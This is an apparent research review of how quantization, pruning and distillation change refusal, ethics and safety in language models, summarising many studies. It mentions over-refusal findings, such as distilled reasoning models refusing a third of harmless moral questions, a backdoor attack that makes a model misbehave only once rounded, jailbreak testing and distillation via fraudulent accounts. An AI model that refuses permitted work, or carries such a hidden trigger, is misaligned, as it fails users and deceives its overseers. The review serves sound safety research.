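The tests covered only three small models from two companies, so the results may not hold for large ones. Kaya was the only human labeller, and labelled replies only in the setting where the reply was already under way. The automatic judge missed many harmful replies in that setting. It found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5's replies, while Kaya found it in an estimated 38%. Most replies stopped at 128 tokens, sometimes just as the model began to comply. The models also always chose the most likely next token,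 whereas deployed chat models usually pick with some randomness.

### Why audits disagree

Audits of rounded models reach conflicting conclusions partly because different 4-bit methods produce different errors. Kaya measured how closely the errors of other methods resembled those of plain rounding, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. GPTQ scored about 0.3, and MXFP4, another 4-bit format, scored about 0.1. Two 4-bit copies of one model can therefore have almost unrelated errors, and they may well behave differently if the pattern of errors determines which way a model's behavior shifts.

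Kadadekar and Kaya got different results from rounded copies of Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ copy refused harmful requests 22.7 percentage points less often than the original, and the GPTQ copy 20.9 points less often. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often than the original. The two researchers used different software, and Kadadekar made harmful requests directly, while Kaya disguised them. Testing both sets of copies on both sets of prompts would show which of these differences matters.

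A more careful count of bits doesn't reliably predict whether a copy will behave differently, either. The Q4_K_M format uses about 5 bits per weight because it stores some parts more precisely. It barely changed refusal in Kadadekar's audit and did not shift Qwen2.5 or Llama in Kaya's tests. But Kaya made another copy of Qwen2.5, also at 5 bits per weight, using plain rounding in groups of 32, and it gave 4.1 points more harmful replies.

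In a larger audit, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 rounded copies made with six methods. Their tests included 1,067 new safety questions. No method was consistently the safest across tests, models and numbers of bits. Methods that train the model further during rounding, such as QLoRA, were among the less safe.

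Some of what audits attribute to rounding may come from that extra training. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on Llama 2 7B. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After extra training on harmless conversations, the 4-bit copies complied with 17 to 42%, and the 8-bit copies with 15 to 42%. Since 8-bit rounding introduces much smaller errors, the training probably caused most of the increase. When the training data consisted of ten harmful examples, 4-bit compliance rose to between 71 and 85%. The paper did not test Google's rounded Gemma 3 models, which also went through extra training.

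Larger models may tolerate rounding better. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, several times as many as any model in Kadadekar's or Kaya's experiments. It refused 98% of directly harmful requests at every level of compression, including in a copy labelled "2-bit" that averages 2.8 bits per weight. A 1-bit version refused the same share, although it appears to be a separately built model rather than a rounded copy of the original. Ferrara's explanation is that safety training targets refusal directly and so gives it wide margins that small errors rarely overcome. This agrees with Shewale and colleagues' finding that larger reward models make fewer decisions by narrow margins, but Ferrara did not measure the margins.

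By the same explanation, rounding should also cause problems in behaviour that safety training never targeted, such as volunteering stereotypes in answers to open questions. Ferrara's main finding is that rounded models often do this while passing the usual checks. The evidence that rounding makes it worse is mixed. On the main test, a small judge from the same family as the model found stereotypes in 4% of the 4-bit copy's answers and 8% of the 1-bit copy's. An independent judge found 24% and 27%, with no clear trend. On a second test, the independent judge's rate rose from 13.5% for the 4-bit copy to 23.0% for the "2-bit" copy. All of these comparisons start from a 4-bit copy, which was already rounded, so they do not measure how much that copy differs from the original.

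The choice of judge also affects the results. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar's automatic keyword check and main judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Kadadekar therefore had a second, stronger model relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the main judge's on 90% of them and confirmed every case in which quality had held up while refusal fell.

Kadadekar also looked for quick ways to tell whether a copy needs a full safety test. Neurons linked to safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in both safe and unsafe copies. The wording of refusals was more useful. Copies that had lost many refusals also tended to lose their stock opening phrases, and their remaining refusals were longer and more varied. A score built from four such features flagged all ten problem copies (nine clear cases and one borderline) and cleared 23 of the 45 copies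 tested. Kadadekar tuned the score on those same copies, so it may work less well on others.

### Repairing refusal

Ordinary rounding methods aim to keep the copy's output close to the original's on ordinary text. Several groups have added refusal to that aim.

Chen and colleagues repair a copy after rounding. They give each prompt to both the original and the copy, then train the copy to make the original's reply more likely and its own less likely. They change only the weights that most influence these replies, by default the top 60%, and round the changes so that the copy remains a 4-bit model. Compliance with harmful requests in Llama 2 7B falls to 1.8%, close to the original's 0.3%. Training all the weights on the same pairs of replies works about as well but takes longer, so the recovery seems to come from the original's replies and not from the choice of weights. The method works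 less well at lower precision, with 5.9% compliance at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, object that such repairs come too late, and build the safety goal into the rounding itself. Their method first rescales and rotates the weights, which changes nothing at full precision but affects what rounding will destroy. It chooses these adjustments to minimize

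L = KL(p_tuned ‖ p_copy) − α × KL(p_pretrained ‖ p_copy).

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the copy's next-token probabilities toward the safety-tuned model's, and the second pushes them away from that model's probabilities before safety training. The second term applies only to the 500 tokens on which the models before and after safety training differ most.

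Wee and colleagues test this under harsh conditions, rounding both the weights and the numbers that pass between layers to 4 bits. On a multiple-choice safety test, Llama 3.1 8B scores 62.6 before rounding, 57.5 after the best rival method and 60.1 after theirs, so their method recovers about half the loss. The test asks the model to pick the right answer, so this is a gain in moral knowledge. On Qwen2 7B the gain is only 0.3 points, although the copy also resisted jailbreaks better than copies made with rival methods. The score of 60.1 may also overstate the method's benefit, because it is the best result from five settings of α, and the other four scored between 58.1 and 59.0.

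The formula can also push a copy too far from the pretrained model. Suppose the pretrained model gives a harmful first word a probability of 50% and the tuned model gives it 10%. With α at 1, the loss keeps falling as the copy's probability for that word drops past 10% toward zero. This contradicts Wee and colleagues' argument that the unrestricted loss is lowest when the copy matches the tuned model exactly. When they applied the push to the whole vocabulary with α at 1, the copy's perplexity rose above 69,000. Restricting the push to 500 tokens kept it near 8. Even so, the formula rewards a copy for differing from the pretrained model more than the tuned model does, which is not the same as preserving the tuned model's values.

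In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use rounding to repair damage from earlier training. Companies often train a chat model further for a particular job, and a few harmful examples in the data can weaken its refusals. Tan and colleagues take the chat model from before this training and find, in each layer, a boundary between its internal responses to harmless and harmful requests. They then choose settings for rounding the retrained model that keep its responses to harmless requests the same as before and put its responses to harmful ones clearly on the harmful side of the boundary. In Llama 2 7B, the average rate of harmful answers falls from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy on a general knowledge exam falls by less than a point.

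The rounded copy in that experiment refuses far more than the model it came from, so the method restores older values instead of preserving current ones. It works at 8 bits, where ordinary rounding caused no significant shift in Kaya's tests. The choice of rounding settings can therefore change refusal a great deal even when the errors are small. The main results from Chen's and Tan's groups do not include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the recovered safety could be the kind of over-caution that Kaya found in Llama. Egashira and colleagues showed, in work that Kaya cites, that an attacker can make a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once rounded.

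## Removing parts of a model

Pruning sets some weights to zero, often half of them, and in its simplest form leaves the rest unchanged, whereas rounding changes every weight a little. Like GPTQ and AWQ, the common pruning methods estimate each weight's influence from a small sample of ordinary text, so they may remove weights that matter only for refusal.

### Scoring the weights

The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) notes that this works for small networks but poorly for large ones. In large language models, a few of the signals reaching each layer are consistently much bigger than the rest, and a small weight on a big signal can matter more than a big weight on a small one. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore introduced Wanda, which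 takes both sizes into account. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on compressing a Polish language model, writes the Wanda score as

S_ij = |w_ij| × ‖x_j‖,

where w_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. The second factor measures how large input j is over the whole sample, as the square root of the sum of its squared values. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores, without any retraining. Engineers call the sample text calibration data.

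Suppose Wanda must remove one of an output's two weights. Weight A is 0.1, and its input is 1 on every token of a 1,000-token sample. Weight B is 0.5, and its input is 4 on tokens that ask for something harmful and 0 on all others. A scores 0.1 × √1000, or 3.2. If the sample contains a single harmful token, B scores 0.5 × 4, or 2.0, and Wanda removes it, even though B contributes twenty times as much as A to the output on a harmful request. With three harmful tokens in the sample, B would have scored 3.5 and been kept. The cruder rule of keeping the larger weight would also have kept B. Without B, the copy will refuse less often if B pushed the model toward refusing, and more often if B pushed it toward helping.

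SparseGPT, the other widely used method, also adjusts the weights that remain. It looks for a pruned layer W′ that minimizes

‖WX − W′X‖²,

where W is the original layer and X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text. An input that never appears in X has no influence on the result.

*UniComp* measured how much the choice of sample matters. The original Llama 3.1 8B solved 77% of a set of school mathematics problems. After SparseGPT removed half its weights using a sample of ordinary web text, it solved 37%. With a sample of mathematics and science problems instead, it solved 55%, and it scored 57% rather than 48% on a broad knowledge exam. *UniComp* did not try a sample of harmful requests, but *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports a gain from protecting the parts of the network that matter most for refusal. With 30% of Llama 2 7B pruned, the protected copy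 decided correctly whether to refuse in 74% of cases, compared with 58% for a copy that had the same kind of pruning without the protection.

Engineers also choose a pattern for the zeros. Scattered pruning can put them anywhere, but the computer usually still stores and multiplies them. In *UniComp*'s tests, scattered zeros in half the weights saved no memory and almost no time. The 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four consecutive weights. Some chips can exploit this pattern, and the 2:4 copies of Llama processed text about 70% faster. The pattern also removes half the weights, but it limits which ones can be removed, so it usually does more damage than scattered pruning. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons or layers, which does make the model smaller, but the model usually needs retraining afterwards.

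### Rare cases

Research on image recognition gave an early reason to expect that pruning would damage rarely used behaviour first. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), by Hooker and colleagues, found that removing many of a network's weights could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged but make it worse at recognising uncommon kinds of image. The images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were also harder for people to classify. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical scans across several datasets, network designs and pruning methods. Pruning generally impaired recognition of rare diseases earlier and more severely than recognition of common ones. The paper's explanation is that training includes so many examples of common diseases that the network learns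 several overlapping ways to recognise them, whereas its recognition of a rare disease may depend on a few weights.

Language models do not follow this pattern consistently. Wu and colleagues tested three of them on facts about well-known and obscure subjects. The original models knew far more of the well-known facts, but pruning removed a larger proportion of those. Under 2:4 and similar patterns, the share of original accuracy kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for obscure facts than for all facts together. Results on a second set of questions were less consistent. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with different tests. Pruned models lost more of their detailed knowledge about particular people and characters than of their general exam knowledge.

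Harmful requests seldom appear in calibration text, but unlike obscure facts, they get a lot of attention in training. Developers deliberately train chat models on them at length, so a model may well have several overlapping ways to refuse. We can't infer from the results on medical scans or obscure facts how well refusal will survive the removal of parts of a model.

### Ability, ethics and safety after compression

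*UniComp* is the broadest direct comparison. It applied seven methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, three kinds of rounding, and two kinds of distillation that build a smaller model from the original. Each pruning method has a scattered and a 2:4 version, and there are 17 copies in total. The tests use more than 40 datasets, and each score is a percentage of the original's score, so 100 means no loss.

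The copies kept factual knowledge better than reasoning. After scattered Wanda pruning, Llama retained 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score. *UniComp* also tested whether copies that retained more ability retained more of six other traits. They did for truthfulness, robustness and ethics, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.90 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the copies in the same order). The correlation for safety was −0.04. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant, but with only 17 copies, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant.

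The safety score averages three parts. The misuse part measures whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, and the jailbreak part measures whether it refuses disguised ones. The over-refusal part is higher when a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table shows seven of the copies.

| Copy | Knowledge | Ethics | Safety | Misuse part | Jailbreak part | Over-refusal part |
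|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, scattered | 84 | 89 | 101 | 90 | 105 | 108 |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 | 61 | 72 | 96 | 68 | 105 | 114 |
| Llama, GPTQ rounding | 100 | 99 | 84 | 102 | 43 | 109 |
| Llama, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 95 | 86 | 84 | 41 | 101 | 111 |
| Qwen, Wanda, scattered | 90 | 98 | 77 | 94 | 40 | 95 |
| Qwen, Wanda, 2:4 | 83 | 92 | 89 | 92 | 94 | 81 |
| Qwen, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 92 | 95 | 72 | 89 | 40 | 86 |

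Removing half of Llama's weights did not lower its safety score, but the model lost a lot of its knowledge. Qwen kept more of its knowledge, but its safety score fell to 77.

The ethics score measures mostly moral knowledge and some general ability. It has three parts: judging described acts, choosing between actions, and what *UniComp* calls awareness, which includes recognising emotions and knowing what a language model can do. After scattered Wanda pruning, Llama's score for judging acts rose from 63 to 68, while its score for choosing actions fell from 99 to 90 and its awareness score fell from 81 to 55. Most of the ethics loss therefore came from awareness, the part least concerned with right and wrong. Qwen's score for choosing actions hardly changed under any kind of pruning.

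Moral knowledge survived better than conduct in the most damaged copies. The distilled Llama in the table chose the right action in 81% of clear-cut cases, down from 99% in the original, but refused only 36% of plainly harmful requests, down from 87%. The difference between these two drops is somewhat smaller than it looks, because a model that guesses between two actions will be right half the time.

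### Whether refusal is separate from ability

Copies that lost more ability tended to refuse fewer plainly harmful requests, but the other two parts of the safety score cancelled this out. If we average *UniComp*'s four ability scores for each copy and rank the copies, we get the same correlation of −0.04 for safety as a whole. The correlation is 0.83 for the misuse part, −0.57 for the jailbreak part and −0.60 for the over-refusal part. This seems a simpler explanation for the near-zero correlation than refusal being a separate module, which compression can damage or spare whatever happens to the rest of the network.

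Over-refusal accounts for some of the cancelling. Llama's 2:4 copy lost about a third of its misuse score, but it gained 14% on the over-refusal part because it refused fewer harmless requests. A copy that refuses less of everything can therefore have nearly the same average as the original. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports both rates separately for small models with whole layers removed. Removing layers cut refusal of unsafe requests in every model family, from 66–97% to 29–51%. The original Qwen model in that study refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned copy on a mixture that included safety prompts brought back both kinds of refusal. Retraining it without them produced a copy that refused 50% of the unsafe requests and 6% of the harmless ones, so it was better than the original on harmless requests.

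The jailbreak scores are the weakest evidence in *UniComp*. They account for nearly all of Qwen's fall to 77, because its jailbreak score dropped from 87 to 35. The program that judged the replies agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak examples. Many of these prompts ask for an answer in an odd format, such as numbers in place of letters, and the judge marked one such refusal as harmful. *UniComp* argues that comparisons between models are still fairly reliable because every model had the same judge. But a compressed copy may follow the formatting instruction less often than its original, and then the judge will make different mistakes on each. The table of published scores may also contain errors. Three copies of Qwen score exactly 35.00 on jailbreaks, and both original models score exactly 86.97, which is also the original Llama's score on misuse. So many exact matches are unlikely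 with 1,300 jailbreak prompts.

Incoherent replies can also be scored as safe. Llama's 2:4 copy scored 28% on a four-option knowledge exam, where guessing would score 25%, yet it kept 96% of its safety score. A program that checks for harmful content will pass a reply that makes no sense, while one that checks for set phrases such as "I cannot", as in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), will count the same reply as a successful attack. This copy's replies can't all have been nonsense, because its misuse score fell by a third, so the judge still found harm in many of them. *UniComp* did not grade whether those replies would have been of any use to a criminal. Sorting replies to both harmful and harmless requests into refusals, usable answers and nonsense would resolve most of this ambiguity.

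Other studies give better evidence that refusal can change on its own. Several, including *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), find that refusal depends on a small share of a model's weights. Pruning can also strengthen refusal. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights chosen to reduce unsafe behaviour, and refusals on a set of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model predicted the text of unsafe prompts about as well as the original did, so it probably still understood them. But when engineers prune for general quality instead, as in most of *UniComp*'s copies, refusal of plain requests and general ability seem to decline together.

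### Social understanding and personality

A copy could keep refusing but get worse at noticing what other people believe or feel. Ning and colleagues tested for this in more than 35 copies of six models, the largest with 70 billion weights. The copies were made with 4-bit rounding and SparseGPT pruning. One benchmark asks what characters in short stories believe, want or mean. On each of its eight tasks, the rounded copies kept an average of 93 to 101% of the original score. The 2:4 copies kept 57% on taking hints, 68% on false beliefs and 85% on recognising a faux pas. On a finer breakdown of the same benchmark, they kept 94% for white lies but 74% for moral emotions. Copies with scattered pruning kept more on hints (80%) and false beliefs (83%).

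Some of these losses probably reflect general damage. On a separate test of emotional understanding, the 2:4 copy of one DeepSeek model scored below chance. After scattered pruning, the same model gave so many unreadable answers that Ning and colleagues could not compute a score. The role-play results fit the distinction between knowledge and conduct better. Pruned models kept 81 to 88% of their scores for knowing facts about the character they were playing, but only 75% for behaving like that character.

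Ning and colleagues also gave the models personality questionnaires written for people. Compression often raised scores for Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy, but no single method was responsible. In Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ rounding raised the psychopathy score from 3.5 to 5.9 on a nine-point scale, while 2:4 pruning left it at 3.5. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, one kind of 4-bit rounding raised the psychopathy score from 2.8 to 7.5, 2:4 pruning raised it to 6.6, and scattered pruning raised it to only 3.5.

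It is easy to read too much into these scores. The 2:4 copy of the large Llama also described itself as less agreeable, down from 5.0 to 3.8 out of 5, and less empathetic, down from 6.7 to 4.0 out of 7. Its neuroticism rose from 1.3 to 2.7 out of 5. Answering partly at random would move all three scores toward the middle of the scale in this way, but it would not explain a psychopathy score of 7.5, well past the middle. Still, a questionnaire records only how a model describes itself, and none of the study's ten benchmarks tested refusal, so nobody knows whether the copies with high scores treated anyone worse.

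## Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one

A rounded or pruned copy starts from the original's weights. Some distilled students begin as pruned versions of the teacher, but most have no link to it except its outputs. A value can reach such a student only if it affects those outputs on the prompts the engineers use.

### The loss function

In the standard form of distillation, both models process the same text, and an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimize as a mixture of two terms. Without an optional setting that flattens both sets of probabilities, it is

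L = (1 − α) × H(y, p_student) + α × KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student).

H is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the student gives a high probability to y, the correct answer in the data. KL measures how far the student is from the teacher, and α sets how much the teacher counts. For a single token,

KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) = the sum, over all words w, of p_teacher(w) × ln(p_teacher(w) / p_student(w)).

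Suppose someone asks whether to hand in a lost wallet, and the reply can only begin with "Yes", "Perhaps" or "No". The teacher gives these words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.085.

The divergence reaches zero only when all three probabilities match. A student that correctly gave "Yes" a 70% probability but swapped the other two probabilities would still have a divergence of 0.069, so this kind of training also teaches the student how the teacher ranks the answers it rarely gives.

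Often engineers have only the teacher's written answers, and they train the student to make those answers more probable. With thousands of answers to the wallet question, this would have the same result as training on the teacher's probabilities, because 70% of the answers would begin with "Yes" and the student with the lowest loss would match that proportion. But if the training data has only one answer to each question, it contains a "Yes" and doesn't show how probable the teacher's other answers were.

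### What the training prompts leave open

The loss is an average over the training prompts. In Wang's symbols, distillation looks for the student S that minimizes

the average, over prompts x drawn from D_distill, of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x)),

where D_distill is the range of prompts used in training. Suppose it contains only mathematics problems. One student gives exactly the teacher's probabilities on every problem and refuses to help with a poisoning. Another does equally well on the problems and helps. Both have a loss of zero. Two students could disagree on every moral question in this way, and the loss would not favour either.

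Where the training loss doesn't constrain the student's behavior, that behavior depends on the student's starting weights and how it generalizes from its training. Most students start as pretrained or chat models with their own habits, and the weights that change during mathematics training also affect those habits. The student may therefore keep its old values, move toward the teacher's, or end up with neither. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report that a student trained only on another model's harmless medical answers gave unsafe replies to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before training. Since the student ended up less safe than the teacher, imitation can't fully explain the change. The training probably weakened the student's existing refusals, as training on harmless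 conversations did in Chen and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2.

Adding harmful requests to the training prompts narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Wang points out that a student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. For example, if the teacher always refuses in its first sentence, the student never sees how to stop halfway through a harmful answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to score them, so the training covers situations that the student's own answers create.

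### Distilled reasoning models

Companies often use distillation to teach a small model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with matched chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights each. The table shows the averages for the distilled models.

| Test | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
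|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity score, instructions to avoid toxic language | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions that invite bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Correct verdicts on whether an act is wrong | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to give such a verdict | 0.5% | 32.0% |
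| Personal data leaked, after examples of protecting it | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of disclosing it | 96.5% | 49.7% |

Toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping at least doubled, and protection of personal data improved. The distilled models also refused to answer a third of harmless moral questions. The fall in correct verdicts is hard to interpret because the only options were "wrong" and "not wrong", and even the chat models did little better than guessing. The largest change was in safety. The share of safe responses to one set of adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%, although the set comes from research on jailbreaking models that also process images.

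Two other ways of making reasoning models raised toxicity more. It reached 31.4% after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and 41.9% after training on written-out reasoning. Training on written-out reasoning is also imitation if another model wrote it, so these figures don't show that imitation raises toxicity the least.

Kini and colleagues propose using the divergence between a reasoning model and its chat model as a warning sign, but it was a poor guide to toxicity in their own data. On the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights diverged by 357 and a model made by reinforcement learning diverged by 346, yet distilled models were much less toxic on average. Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, and small differences at each token add up whether or not they matter.

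The comparison is with chat models, not the teachers, so it cannot show whether the stereotyping came from the teachers or from damage to earlier training. To find out, researchers need teachers that differ in little besides their values.

### Correct answers that carry a disposition

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made such teachers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Another model, Claude Fable 5, generated 22 scenarios that end in a decision. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3 to continue the scenarios by accepting harm to people and another to continue them by avoiding it. Both versions and the unaltered model then answered science and reasoning questions. They kept only correct answers to questions that all three models had answered correctly at least once. The resulting training data contained no refusals or harmful requests.

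They used these answers to train three student models, one from an earlier Qwen generation and two from other companies. They then tested the students on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model avoided the risk.

| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
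|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as student | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B as student | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The students shifted in the same direction as their teachers, but by different amounts. Training for harm avoidance had raised the teacher's rate by only 6 points, but its Qwen2.5 student scored 13 points above the student of the unaltered teacher. Some of this is general caution, since the harm-avoiding teacher and its students also gave up their objective more often when only property was at risk. A third student, Ministral 8B, showed the same order. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite hardly showed it.

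Tests of refusal would not have detected the shift, because students of the different teachers showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests. Tang and Yen conclude that the disposition they trained into the teachers transfers more reliably than safety in general. But the teachers hardly differed in refusal, complying with 5.5% and 5.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, so they had almost no difference to pass on.

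At about 2% of the positions in the answers, the two altered teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of other positions made little difference. Having another model reword the answers did not remove the gap. In on-policy distillation, where the students wrote every word themselves, students trained on the harm-accepting teacher's scores still avoided harm 7 to 9 points less often than those trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores.

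Later safety training reduced the effect but did not erase it. Tang and Yen trained the students of the unaltered and harm-accepting teachers to prefer safer answers. The gap in harm avoidance between the two groups fell from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Compliance with the HarmBench requests fell to 7% or less in all four students. A company that distilled a model from a harm-accepting teacher and then gave it safety training could therefore see good refusal scores, even though the model still put its objective ahead of people more often than if its teacher had been unaltered.

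### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 small networks on images, sounds and text to find out which of a teacher's answers a student copies. For comparison, they trained similar networks without a teacher, or with a fake teacher that assigned every answer the same probability. They then measured how much distillation raised agreement with the real teacher, separately for its correct and incorrect answers. In a network that predicted Shakespeare letter by letter, distillation raised agreement by up to 10% on the teacher's mistakes and by just over 2% on its correct answers. The same pattern appeared with images and sound wherever the teacher clearly influenced the student.

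Larger students copied proportionately more mistakes. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened the Shakespeare student from a tenth of the teacher's width to the teacher's full width, its extra agreement with the teacher grew about 2.4 times on correct answers and more than five times on mistakes.

This imbalance arises partly because networks trained without the teacher learn from the same data and already get many of the same answers right. The teacher mainly adds what the data alone would not have taught, which in these experiments was mostly mistakes. By the same reasoning, a teacher's unusual virtues should transfer about as readily as its unusual faults, provided its outputs reveal them. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test values, but the shifts in both directions in Tang and Yen's experiment support this prediction.

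The fake teacher often produced the most accurate networks for images and sounds. A student's good score therefore may not come from anything it learned from its teacher, and is weak evidence that the student acquired the teacher's other traits.

### Refusals from another company's model

The companies with the most widely used models say that rivals distill those models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

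Anthropic argues that models trained by imitation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) adds that companies have released such models without proportionally robust safeguards. The argument is plausible because the smaller model is trained to match the collected answers, and a company that collects answers about code and mathematics will collect few refusals. But Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and weak safeguards could also mean that a model's makers did little safety training of their own.

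Tang and Yen's results offer a more direct test, because Granite and its teacher come from different companies, IBM and Alibaba. The unaltered teacher complied with 4.5% of the HarmBench requests, its Granite student with 9.0% and its Qwen2.5 student with 21.0%. On a second set of harmful requests, the teacher complied with 29.1%, Granite with 24.6% and Qwen2.5 with 48.9%. The two students differed by 12 and 24 points despite having the same teacher, which suggests that how often they refused depended more on their own earlier training than on the teacher. Tang and Yen's training data contained no refusals for the students to imitate.

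Students that train on a teacher's handling of harmful requests inherit more of its safety behavior, but not all of it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports a safety gap between teachers and students that learned from the teachers' written reasoning about safety. The choice of teacher also affected how safe the students became, and a weak teacher could make a student worse. A Qwen student with 14 billion weights lost about half of its general usefulness after learning from the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion.

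Imperfect copying can also help by leaving out a teacher's flaws. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was artificially pushed toward refusal and refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students became safer without learning to refuse harmless instructions.

Even the format of the training text may matter. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined students distilled with and without the markers that separate a user's words from the model's. In students distilled without these markers, adding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal in the original model reduced harmful compliance in all three model families. With this addition, the students could evidently still refuse, though the test used only 40 harmful prompts.

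### Repairing a student without its training data

Someone who downloads a distilled model usually has neither its teacher nor the data from its distillation. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, therefore use pairs of good and bad answers, such as a statement about repaying a loan and one about never repaying it, along with ordinary text in place of the missing data. They change the weights θ in a single step,

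θ_new = θ − β × (G + λI)⁻¹ × g.

Moving the weights along the gradient g would make the good answers less likely relative to the bad ones, so the minus sign moves them the other way. G measures how strongly each change in the weights would disturb the model's predictions on the ordinary text. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the step in directions that would disturb them a lot. The number β sets the size of the step, and λ (multiplied by I, the identity matrix) keeps the calculation stable.

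Repair improved ethics scores by 5.3 to 8.6% and truthfulness scores by 1.6 to 6.1% in six students with between 120 million and 1.2 billion weights, while raising perplexity by at most 1.6%. The scores are logarithms of odds, so we can't tell from these percentages how many answers changed. The largest ethics improvement was from −3.51 to −3.81, on a scale where lower is better. The scores also depend on the probability the model assigns to certain fixed sentences, which is closer to moral knowledge than to conduct. Shubham and colleagues compare each repaired student with the same student before repair and not with its teacher, so they show that a small correction is possible with little increase in perplexity, but not that it restores the values lost in distillation.

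### What a student never learns

Distillation can also remove something the teacher has but does not display. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the outputs of the English-only model. One student started from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. Both students came to match their teacher almost perfectly.

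All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started as the bilingual model picked up Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The bilingual model's Korean had survived in its weights, even though its outputs had become nearly the same as those of a model that had never seen the language. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the hidden ability was multiplication and division, gave the same result.

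In practice, nobody has a teacher that never learned the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore used three standard unlearning methods to suppress the bilingual model's Korean, then distilled each resulting model into a student with random starting weights. The students learned Korean much more slowly than their teachers relearned it, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. One method gave a smaller benefit in arithmetic, where it had worked less well on the teacher.

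Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so researchers also tried adding noise to a copy of the suppressed model's weights, then training that copy to imitate the suppressed model. More noise made the unwanted ability harder to recover. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much compute.

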